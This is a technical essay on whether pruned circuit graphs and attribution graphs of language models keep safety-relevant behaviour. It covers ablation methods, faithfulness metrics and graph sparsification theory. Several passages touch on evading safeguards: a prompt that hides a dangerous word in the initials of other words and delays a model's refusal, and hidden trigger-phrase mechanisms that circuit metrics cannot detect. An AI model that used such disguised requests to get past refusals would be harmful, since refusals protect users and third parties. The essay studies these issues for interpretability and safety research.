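# Whether sparse circuit graphs preserve the model behaviours that matter for safety

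## Circuits, edges and ablation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its outputs. For language models, the usual product is a circuit. Researchers draw the model as a computational graph, whose nodes are parts of the model and whose edges are what one part passes to another, and delete nearly everything that seems not to matter for one behaviour. The small graph that remains is the circuit. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, has about 32,000 edges in this form. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ran an automatic search that kept 68 of them as the circuit for completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

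Sparse circuit graphs are appealing for AI safety because a person can read a graph of a few dozen nodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced that refusal through a graph of the model's internals. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, they also found several dozen nodes that were consistently influential when the model refused. Anyone who studies those nodes will want to know whether the model will also refuse requests that nobody tried.

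One case in the same paper is a reason for caution. When a prompt hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words, the model began to comply and stopped only when it started a new sentence. According to the graph, the model had assembled the word letter by letter without ever representing the whole word, so its refusal mechanism, though intact, was not triggered until its own output had made the subject plain. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts.

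### How a transformer becomes a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers. In each layer, attention heads and MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) add to this vector. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while MLP blocks process each position on its own. At the end, the model converts the vector into a logit (raw score) for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities.

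Nothing overwrites the stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, its value at any point is simply the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs:

input to a component = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ

Here e is the embedding and o₁ to oₙ are the outputs of the n components before it. Each term of the sum is an edge, so a head in the second layer connects directly to a head in the eleventh. Multiplying the earlier component's write matrix by the later one's read matrix gives a virtual weight, the strength of their direct link. This construction makes the graph dense, so a sparse graph always results from a choice to drop edges.

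Attention heads and MLP blocks do many unrelated jobs, so newer work often uses finer nodes, such as features. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activations that tends to represent one concept. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get features from a transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks using only a few active features at a time. They then replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder to form a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts, in a set that left out the easy tokens.

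To make the replacement model's output match the original's on a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add error nodes, which hold whatever the transcoder missed, and freeze the attention patterns. The match on that prompt is then exact, and the resulting model's graph is called an attribution graph. The weight of an edge is the source feature's activation times the virtual weight. The graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. An exact match on one prompt does not show that the two models would react the same way if a feature were disturbed, a property they call mechanistic faithfulness.

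### Ways of deleting a part

Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a substitute, because later components still need an input. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation, also called activation patching or interchange intervention, uses the component's activation on another prompt, usually a "corrupted" one with the same form but a different answer.

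These substitutes remove different things. Zero is an arbitrary value, and using it removes the average activation, which later components may rely on as a constant offset. A mean keeps whatever is constant across the reference prompts and removes what varies. Resampling does much the same but also adds the signal for a wrong answer. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) illustrates this with a task in which Pythia 2.8B must name an athlete's sport out of three. Mean-ablating the whole model reduces accuracy to about 33%, which is chance, while resampling it reduces accuracy to 0% because the corrupted prompt always names an athlete from a different sport.

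An ablation can also target a node or an edge. Ablating a node changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge replaces only one term in the sum that one later component receives.

### The indirect object circuit

The best-studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small across 100,000 such sentences. The right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable.

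They attributed most of this performance to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, active at particular token positions (1.1% of all pairs of head and position). Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-Inhibition Heads use that signal to steer later heads away from "John". Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Other heads help detect the repetition, and two Negative Name Movers lower the model's score for the right answer. The circuit also includes eight Backup Name Movers, which mostly matter once the regular ones are removed. They left the MLP blocks in place throughout, and the model fails at the task without them, so the 26 heads can't perform it on their own.

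For the deletions, the team used mean ablation over "ABC prompts", which have the same sentence templates but three unrelated names. Every IOI sentence repeats one name, so averaging over those sentences would have preserved that information, which is part of the solution.

### Faithfulness, completeness, minimality

Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F(C) the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria.

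A circuit C is faithful to a model M if |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F measures performance on the task. For the IOI circuit, the gap is 0.46 and the full model scores 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still miss half the story. Suppose a model has two separate pathways, either of which can do the job alone. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. Completeness catches the omission by knocking the same parts K out of both the circuit and the model. For every K ⊆ C, the incompleteness score

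|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. If K is the one pathway in the circuit, then C∖K is empty and fails, while M∖K carries on with the other pathway, and the score is large. Nobody can check every K, so the team sampled. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A greedy search for the worst case found sets that scored up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original effect, so the circuit fails its hardest test.

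Minimality asks that no node be idle. For every node v in C there should be some set K of other circuit nodes for which

|F(C∖(K∪{v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. Every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar.

A circuit can score better on faithfulness and still be a worse account of the mechanism. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model, closer than the full 26 heads, but it was much easier to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete.

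*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, a post by Niels and Iván from a research training programme, shows that the formulas for completeness and minimality can also give odd results. Suppose node A does a task alone, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. The circuit {A, +1} is incomplete, but removing the +1 node makes it complete. The circuit {A, +1, −1} counts as minimal even though the +1 and −1 nodes are useless as a pair, because the minimality test removes nodes one at a time.

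Usage has also drifted. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) rescales faithfulness to run from the fully ablated model at 0 to the intact model at 1:

(F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Under the newer definition, "completeness" means that ablating the circuit should do as much damage as ablating everything. Faithfulness and this newer completeness are both special cases of the 2022 criterion, which considers subsets K of the circuit C. Faithfulness is the case where K is empty, and the newer completeness is the case where K is all of C. The IOI circuit failed the 2022 criterion for sets K that were neither empty nor all of C.

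Logit difference compares only two tokens. Many automatic methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which takes in the full model's whole next-token distribution P and the circuit's distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) ln [P(t) / Q(t)]

The sum runs over all tokens t and is measured in nats. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. Conmy and colleagues average the divergence over a set of prompts. Because P(t) multiplies each term, unlikely tokens contribute little. If the circuit lowers a token's probability from the model's 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and scales up the other probabilities proportionally, the divergence is about 0.0014 nats. Shifting an even choice between two tokens to 55–45 produces a divergence of about 0.005 nats.

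### One circuit, many scores

The 87% figure describes the IOI circuit under one particular test method. Miller and colleagues reran the test with small, reasonable-looking changes.

| Change to the test | Measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges outside the circuit instead of nodes | Much higher; the median is well over 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
| Resample instead of taking a mean | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
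| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Higher |

A score above 100% means that the isolated circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is awkward because edges at specific positions most closely match what the original paper proposed. Scores for individual prompts also vary widely around all of these averages. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

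There is also no fixed way to convert scores from one procedure to another. For IOI, the edge test gave the higher score. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found the reverse in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task in five small Pythia models. Keeping every outgoing edge of the circuit's nodes, rather than only the edges the search had selected, inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

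Finding a circuit is as sensitive to the choice of method as testing one. Zhang and Nanda (2023) searched for the IOI heads again in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupting the prompt either by swapping a name or by adding random noise to its embedding. When they measured effects by the probability of the right answer, swapping identified three of the four S-Inhibition Heads and neither Duplicate Token Head, while noise identified two S-Inhibition Heads and one Duplicate Token Head. Noise also made a head that the original study had found helpful look harmful, probably because it pushes the model into states it never normally enters.

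The problem persists in newer models. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses resample ablation throughout. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing Python documentation score 0.00 on Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and 0.92 on Llama-3.2-1B. Sensitivity appears to grow with the share of edges ablated, and circuits that withstand a change of ablation rule generally keep most of the graph, so the problem seems worst for sparse circuits. Some measurements are less sensitive. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), a method for finding the IOI backup heads works about equally well under four kinds of substitute value.

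Part of this is measurement error that better methods would fix, such as testing edges when the circuit consists of edges. The rest arises because the choice of ablation helps define the task. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every input, so resampling doesn't change them and the edge appears unnecessary. Zero ablation removes them, and the edge becomes essential. Both results are correct. For IOI, zero ablation tests for the components that determine that a name should come next as well as those that pick the name, while ablating with a mean over similar sentences tests only for those that pick the name.

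A refusal circuit would have the same ambiguity. If the reference prompts are all harmful requests, mean ablation preserves the information that the request is harmful, so the resulting circuit can leave out the components that recognise harm, which are the ones that matter to someone worried about disguised requests.

### What a safety user needs kept

Someone who relies on a pruned graph for safety needs it to preserve the model's behaviour on rare inputs, the tails of its output distribution, and the effects of interventions. They also need the graph to show all of the model's mechanisms.

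The IOI circuit provides some evidence that circuits can help people find a model's failures on rare inputs. The circuit depends on spotting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeats the other name too. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The team conceded that people could have found this weakness without the circuit, and they did not fully understand what the heads were doing on the altered sentences.

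Low-probability outputs matter when a model has millions of users, because a harmful continuation with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will turn up regularly. Average KL divergence barely changes whether or not the circuit reproduces that continuation.

Developers may intervene on a model to switch a behaviour off, or to predict what happens when a component fails. Completeness is the most relevant of the three criteria here because it compares the circuit and the model under the same knockouts. None of the three measures whether a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models with circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks. Under one common scoring method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. Circuits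 made of individual neurons were far more specific, but they varied so much between examples that hardly any neurons recurred.

Hidden mechanisms are the hardest of the four, because F is an average over prompts for one task. A mechanism that is inactive on all of those prompts, such as a response to a secret trigger phrase, changes none of the three scores, whichever ablation the researchers use.

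## How edges are scored and removed

Most circuit-finding methods score every edge and drop those that score too low. An edge dropped under one scoring rule may be kept under another. Most rules score an edge by its effect on one task over a set of prompts, whereas attribution graphs describe a single prompt and have their own pruning rule.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, automates what researchers had been doing by hand. It needs a computational graph, a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts and a threshold τ. The search starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each node it resample-ablates the incoming edges one at a time, rerunning the model for each. Let G be the full model, H the graph as pruned so far, and H′ the same graph without the edge under test. ACDC deletes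 the edge permanently if

D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ

where D is the average KL divergence.

The search tests each edge in a graph thinned by earlier deletions, so the order of testing can matter. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of a node's incoming edges changed the result. Small losses can also add up, because each deletion may raise the divergence by almost τ. After n deletions, the rule guarantees only that the total increase is below nτ, and a search can delete tens of thousands of edges.

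ACDC's results also depended on the signal substituted for a removed edge. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when the substitute came from corrupted prompts, but with zero ablation it recovered the true circuit at any threshold above zero.

ACDC's main drawback is the amount of compute it needs, because it tests each edge with a separate run over the prompts. This makes it impractical for large prompt sets and for models with billions of parameters.

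### Estimating effects from gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those thousands of runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, treat the task metric L as a function of the edge's signal e and approximate it with a straight line:

effect of corrupting the edge ≈ (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e

The gradient comes from the clean prompt. An edge's score is the absolute value of this estimate, averaged over prompt pairs, and the k highest-scoring edges form the circuit. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores for all edges at once.

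On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's estimates correlated weakly with the true effects of ablation (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large. EAP still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on the IOI and year-completion tasks, though not on the documentation task. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

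A straight-line approximation fails badly where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with an edge's signal until the signal reaches 1, then stays flat. The signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge lowers the metric by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. With KL divergence as the metric, every edge scores zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing is ablated and all its gradients are zero there.

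Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fix this with integrated gradients, a technique that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. For an edge from node u to node v, their EAP-IG score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂zᵥ, with the gradient taken at the inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) for k = 1, …, m

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, ∂L/∂zᵥ is the gradient at v's input, and x and x′ are the two prompts' embeddings. They use m = 5. In the example above, if the signal varies linearly with the blend of inputs, its values at the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so its average is 0.4 and the score is −0.8, close to the true change of −1.

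Hanna and colleagues build the circuit by starting at the output and repeatedly adding the connected edge with the largest absolute score. They then remove any node left without inputs or without outputs. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of GPT-2 small's edges that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance. Across six tasks, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and clearly more faithful on several, even though both methods' circuits overlapped heavily with reference circuits. High overlap with a known circuit is therefore weak evidence that a new circuit is faithful.

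Both gradient methods score each edge with the rest of the model intact, which is a problem when edges are redundant. If either of two edges is enough on its own, removing just one has no effect, so a top-k rule would drop both even with perfect estimates. ACDC would delete whichever it tested first and keep the other, because removing the second edge would then have an effect.

### Learning which edges to keep

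Edge Pruning judges the edges together. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, freeze the model's weights and attach to each edge a trainable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. The input to node i becomes

Σⱼ [mⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − mⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

where yⱼ is node j's output in the current run, ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and mⱼᵢ is the mask on the edge between them. A mask of 1 leaves the edge alone, and a mask of 0 is a full resample ablation. Training adjusts all the masks at once to lower the KL divergence from the full model, with a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, a cut-off such as 0.5 turns every mask into a 0 or a 1.

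On a version of the indirect object identification (IOI) task with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at equal faithfulness. It also recovered the true circuit in two compiled transformers. Bhaskar and colleagues applied it to CodeLlama-13B and matched the model's performance at evaluating Boolean expressions with about 1,500 of its 3.88 million edges, or about 0.04%.

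Training the masks jointly still removes backup edges, because once one of two interchangeable edges is in the circuit, keeping the other increases the sparsity penalty without improving the output. The training objective also measures only the output, so a subgraph can produce the right answer through a computation the full model doesn't use.

### Which rules score best

The standard comparison is now the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*. It covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours and school science questions, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Each method supplies circuits Cₖ of several sizes, where k is the share of edges kept, from 0.1% upwards. With f as the rescaled faithfulness, on which the intact model scores 1, the benchmark computes two numbers:

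CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk  and  CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

CPR (circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that do the task better. CMD (circuit–model distance) measures how far the circuits' performance is from the model's, whether better or worse, so zero is best. Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based scores and learned masks did best, so ACDC is mainly of historical interest.

The main methods have similar CMD scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for IOI on GPT-2 small, choosing edges at random scored 0.75, EAP and EAP-IG both scored 0.03, and the best competition entries scored 0.02. On the harder science questions with Llama 3.1, EAP scored 0.18, slightly ahead of EAP-IG at 0.22. A newer method, RelP, changes how gradients pass through parts of the transformer. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse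 in the Neuron Basis*, it had the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and came second on the other two.

Matryoshka Attribution learns masks for all circuit sizes at once by drawing a random edge budget in every training step, which produces a single ranking of the edges. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the method leads the official leaderboard on CPR with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

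A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so an average of 5.6 means that the circuits' margin in favour of the right answer is several times the model's. A high CPR therefore shows that a method finds the parts that help with a task, but a circuit can score highly and still behave quite unlike the model. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw themselves, and add that the score mostly reflects large circuits. Circuits with under 10% of the edges make up only a tenth of the range of sizes, and few of the graphs that anyone would try to read are larger than that.

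The benchmark also ranks edges differently for the two metrics, using signed scores for CPR and absolute scores for CMD. Ranking by signed score first removes the edges that work against the task. If the task metric were compliance with a request, the edges that contribute to a refusal would have negative scores, so this ranking would remove them first.

### Pruning an attribution graph

An attribution graph starts with edge weights already in place, so the question is which nodes matter to the output once all indirect paths are counted. Ameisen and colleagues prune in two passes, first nodes and then edges:

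1. Write the graph as a matrix in which row t, column s holds the weight of the edge from s to t.
2. Replace each weight with its absolute value.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that every node's inputs sum to 1. Call the result A.
4. Compute the influence matrix B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
5. Score each node by its influence on the output tokens, weighting each token by its probability.
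6. Rank the nodes and keep the top ones that together hold about 80% of the total influence.
7. Repeat the calculation on the remaining graph, score each edge by its entry in A times the influence of the node it feeds, and keep the edges that hold 98% of the total.

The kth power of A gives the total strength of paths that are k steps long. If a feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a second feature, which supplies 0.4 of the input to an output token, that two-step path contributes 0.2 to A². Signals only move forwards through the model, so the powers eventually reach zero and their sum is finite.

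With these defaults the number of edges typically falls by a factor of about 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand, balancing important paths against readability. They show the effect of the node threshold on one prompt, in which the model must finish the acronym for "The International Advanced Security Group":

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
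|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while the last step removes only 28 nodes but reduces it by 0.12. The weakest nodes matter little individually, but going from 0.95 to the default removes 181 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.17 in total.

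*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines "completeness" differently, as the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or token embeddings rather than error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output. Pruned nodes also count as errors. A score of 0.70 means that the graph shows the source of 70% of the influence-weighted input, measured in absolute terms. The replacement score is stricter and counts only paths that run from the prompt to the output entirely through features. On one prompt, two kinds of transcoder had nearly equal completeness, 0.80 and 0.78, but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

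The graph score involves no knockouts, unlike completeness in circuit discovery. A backup feature that is inactive on the prompt has no node and no influence, so leaving it out does not lower the score. A graph could therefore score a perfect 1 without including any of the model's backups.

Some tools change the definition again. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring features and graphs, counts a feature as explained only if the user has put it into a group. Scores from different tools are therefore hard to compare.

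### When inputs cancel

Taking absolute values in step 2 discards the signs, which can matter a great deal. Suppose three nodes feed one output directly:

| Input | Contribution | Share of absolute total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| b | −0.8 | 44% | 94% |
| c | +0.1 | 6% | 100% |

The net result is 0.2. Inputs a and b are enough to reach the 80% node threshold, so the rule keeps them and drops c. Together, a and b sum to 0.1, so c supplied half of the net result, yet the completeness score is 0.94. (Taken literally, the published pseudocode stops just before the running share passes 80%. In such a small graph, that would leave only a, and a net result of 0.9.) The 98% edge threshold would have kept c, but the node threshold is applied first.

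The error can even reverse the sign. If b contributes −0.95, the full sum is +0.05 and the surviving pair sums to −0.05.

Keeping a and b is sensible if the aim is to show a reader the main influences, since an explanation should probably include two large opposing effects. It's a poor choice if the aim is to predict the output, or what happens when someone removes b. The rule also leaves the weights of the surviving edges unchanged. Sampling by effective resistance, a method from graph theory, instead scales up the edges it keeps to compensate for those it drops.

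Scores also depend on the order of operations. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trace circuits in an image generator. They add up each feature's signed contributions over all positions in the image before ranking the features, so a feature that contributes +0.9 at one position and −0.8 at another is ranked with a score of +0.1. They acknowledge that this can hide cancellations.

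### How much depends on the threshold and the data

Mazur and colleagues use the same 80% and 98% cut-offs as Ameisen and colleagues. In their image model, pruning cuts nodes by a factor of 2.4 and edges by a factor of about 10, compared with roughly 10 and 500 in the language model. Part of the gap comes from merging positions before pruning and from keeping every error node. Readers can therefore infer little about a graph's sparsity from knowing that it was pruned at 80%.

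*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) directly measures how pruning thresholds affect which edges survive. It prunes one attribution graph under several settings and scores each edge's stability as the fraction of settings under which it survives. With three settings on short factual prompts, only 2.5% of the edges that appeared in any of the pruned graphs appeared in all three, and 73% appeared in only one.

Those figures overstate how much the graphs vary, because each of the three settings was strictly looser than the one before. The stable 2.5% is the graph from the strictest setting, and the 73% are edges that appear only at the loosest. A fairer test used nine settings that traded a strict node threshold against a loose edge threshold, or the reverse. The average overlap between two graphs (shared edges as a fraction of all edges in either graph) was 0.33 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.35 for Llama-3.2-1B.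 Two analysts with defensible settings could easily publish graphs that are mostly different.

Parekh suggests reporting the edges that survive every setting and treating those that survive in fewer than half as noise. The stable edges do capture part of what determines the output. Replacing the activations of their nodes with those from another prompt moved the output towards that prompt's answer. The shift was 57% as large as the shift from replacing every node that appears in any of the graphs, compared with 20% for the same number of random nodes.

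It is less clear that the unstable edges are noise. In a grid of 25 settings, edges that survived every setting had about 70 times the average influence of edges that survived only one, so stability largely reflects strength. Stability correlated at only 0.29 with the effect of ablating an edge. The stable graphs retain 81% of the total edge weight for Gemma and 89% for Llama, but those totals use absolute values, and the misleading pair in the example above would score 94% on the same measure. The study covers two small models. Every setting also starts from the same attributions, so a mechanism missing from them would not appear at any threshold.

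Scores also change with the prompts used to compute them. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) computed EAP-IG scores on 10 resamples of the same task's prompts. Some edges had a positive score in some resamples and a negative one in others, so the choice of prompts determined whether they seemed to help or hurt. This happened to 9.1% of edges for IOI on GPT-2 small and 6.5% for multiple-choice questions on Qwen-2.5.

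One way to handle edges whose scores have unstable signs is to filter them out. Nikankin and colleagues kept an edge only if the 95% confidence interval of its score lay entirely on one side of zero. This raised CPR in most of their tests, but in four of six it made the circuits match the model less closely, as measured by CMD. For IOI on Qwen-2.5, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. In those four tests, the removed edges together helped the circuits match the model. The filter removes edges with small scores as well as those with unstable signs, so the results don't show which kind mattered.

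Nikankin and colleagues also tried choosing edges with integer programming, which finds the connected circuit with the highest possible total score for a given set of edge scores. The usual greedy search may miss this circuit. In early experiments, integer programming raised the total score considerably but barely improved faithfulness. They take this as a sign that even the best edge scores are still fairly inaccurate estimates of the edges' true importance.

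## What graph sparsification theory guarantees, and why circuits fall outside it

None of these pruning rules comes with a useful bound on how far the pruned graph can deviate from the full one. Researchers in graph algorithms have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s, because many computations on a network slow down as its number of edges grows. They developed sparsifiers, which are graphs on the same nodes with far fewer edges that provably preserve a stated property of the original to within a chosen error ε. The proofs rely on assumptions about the graph, most of which the computational graph of a language model does not satisfy.

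### Preserving every cut

A cut divides a graph's nodes into two groups. Its value is the total weight of the edges between the groups, which limits how much can flow from one to the other. A cut sparsifier preserves the value of every cut to within a factor of 1 ± ε.

The obvious method is to keep each edge with some probability p and multiply the weights of the kept edges by 1/p. Every cut then has the right value on average. Large cuts are also close to their true value, because the errors on their many edges average out, but small cuts are not. If a single edge joins two halves of a graph and p is 0.1, the cut between them is zero nine times out of ten and ten times its true value otherwise.

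Benczúr and Karger, in *Randomized Approximation Schemes for Cuts and Flows in Capacitated Graphs*, solve this by sampling edges at different rates. They give each edge e a strength kₑ, which is the largest k for which some part of the graph contains both ends of the edge and has no cut smaller than k. In a graph with n nodes and unit weights, they keep each edge with probability

pₑ = min(1, ρ/kₑ), where ρ = 3(d + 4) ln n / ε²

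and give it the weight 1/pₑ. Edges in densely connected regions have high strength, so most of them can go. An edge that is the only link between two regions has strength 1 and always stays. With probability at least 1 − n⁻ᵈ, every cut is then within 1 ± ε of its original value. Benczúr and Karger also prove that the values of 1/kₑ add up to at most n − 1, so the expected number of edges is at most ρ(n − 1). In the usual notation this is O(n log n/ε²), where O leaves out constant factors.

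Those constants matter at the size of real circuit graphs. For n = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and d = 1, ρ is about 13,800. An edge in a graph of that size can have a strength of at most 9,999, so every pₑ is 1 and the method removes no edges.

### From cuts to every vector

Spectral sparsifiers, which Spielman and Teng (2008), in *Spectral Sparsification of Graphs*, define and construct, meet a stricter standard. Give every node u a number x(u) and compute

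xᵀLx = Σ wᵤᵥ (x(u) − x(v))²

where the sum runs over all edges and wᵤᵥ is an edge's weight. L is the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each node's total edge weight on the diagonal and minus the edge weights elsewhere. If the edges are resistors and x gives the voltages, xᵀLx is the power that the network dissipates. A graph with Laplacian L̃ is a spectral sparsifier if

(1 − ε) xᵀLx ≤ xᵀL̃x ≤ (1 + ε) xᵀLx for all x

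When x is 1 on one group of nodes and 0 on the other, xᵀLx is the value of the cut between them, so every spectral sparsifier is also a cut sparsifier.

Preserving every cut does not guarantee preserving xᵀLx for every x, as Spielman and Teng show with a ring of node groups. Suppose the ring has 1,000 groups of 10 nodes, every node connects to all the nodes in the two neighbouring groups, and one extra edge connects two nodes on opposite sides of the ring. Any cut that crosses the extra edge also crosses at least 20 others, so dropping it changes no cut by more than 5%. Let x assign each node its group's distance around the ring from one end of the extra edge. Each of the 100,000 ring edges then contributes 1 to xᵀLx, while the extra edge contributes 500², or 250,000. Dropping the extra edge reduces the total from 350,000 to 100,000, a change that checking only cuts would not reveal.

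### Sampling by effective resistance

Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Graph Sparsification by Effective Resistances*, found a simple way to build spectral sparsifiers. They treat each edge as a wire with conductance wₑ, so that its own resistance is 1/wₑ. The effective resistance Rₑ is the voltage between the edge's two ends when one unit of current enters at one end and leaves at the other. It is low if there are many other routes between them. The method has three steps:

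1. Compute Rₑ for every edge.
2. Draw q edges at random, with replacement, choosing edge e with probability pₑ = wₑRₑ/(n − 1).
3. Each time an edge comes up, add wₑ/(q pₑ) to its weight in the new graph.

The third step makes each edge's expected weight equal to its original weight. The product wₑRₑ lies between 0 and 1, and the products in a connected graph add up to n − 1. A value of 1 means the edge is the only route between its ends.

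Batson, Spielman and Srivastava (2008), in *Twice-Ramanujan Sparsifiers*, replaced the random draws with a slower, deterministic procedure that needs fewer edges. For any d > 1 it produces a graph with at most d(n − 1) edges, rounded up, for which

xᵀLx ≤ xᵀL̃x ≤ [(d + 1 + 2√d)/(d + 1 − 2√d)] xᵀLx

According to *Towards Resistance Sparsifiers* (2015), the resulting bound of O(n/ε²) edges is the best possible. The table below lists the size of Spielman and Teng's original construction as given in *Sparse quadratic forms and their geometric applications (after Batson, Spielman and Srivastava)* (2011).

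| Construction | What it preserves | Number of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Benczúr and Karger | Every cut | O(n log n/ε²) |
| Spielman and Teng | xᵀLx for all x | O(n (log n)⁷/ε²) |
| Spielman and Srivastava | xᵀLx for all x | O(n log n/ε²) |
| Batson and colleagues | xᵀLx for all x | O(n/ε²) |

A sparsified graph can still be too large to read. For a graph of 10,000 nodes with all 50 million possible edges, the formula of Batson and colleagues requires 4.4 million edges, or nearly 900 at each node, to stay within about 10% of the original. The circuit that Conmy and colleagues found in GPT-2 small has 68 edges, too few for a sparsifier of the whole model. A sparsifier of a connected graph has to stay connected, which takes at least n − 1 edges for n nodes, and GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads alone. A circuit can be so much smaller because it only has to account for one task.

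### A weak edge that matters

An edge's weight is a poor guide to whether to keep it. For example, two complete graphs of 10 nodes each might have internal edges of weight 1 and be joined only by an edge of weight 0.01. Spielman and Teng use a similar example in which every edge has weight 1.

Current between the endpoints of an ordinary edge can flow through the edge itself, with resistance 1, or through any of the eight other nodes, with resistance 2 each. By symmetry, those eight nodes are at the same voltage, so no current flows between them. The total conductance is 1 + 8 × ½ = 5, so the effective resistance is 1/5 = 0.2. The bridge has no alternative route, so its effective resistance is just its own resistance, 1/0.01 = 100.

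| Edges | Number | Weight | Effective resistance | Weight × resistance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| All others | 90 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 18 |

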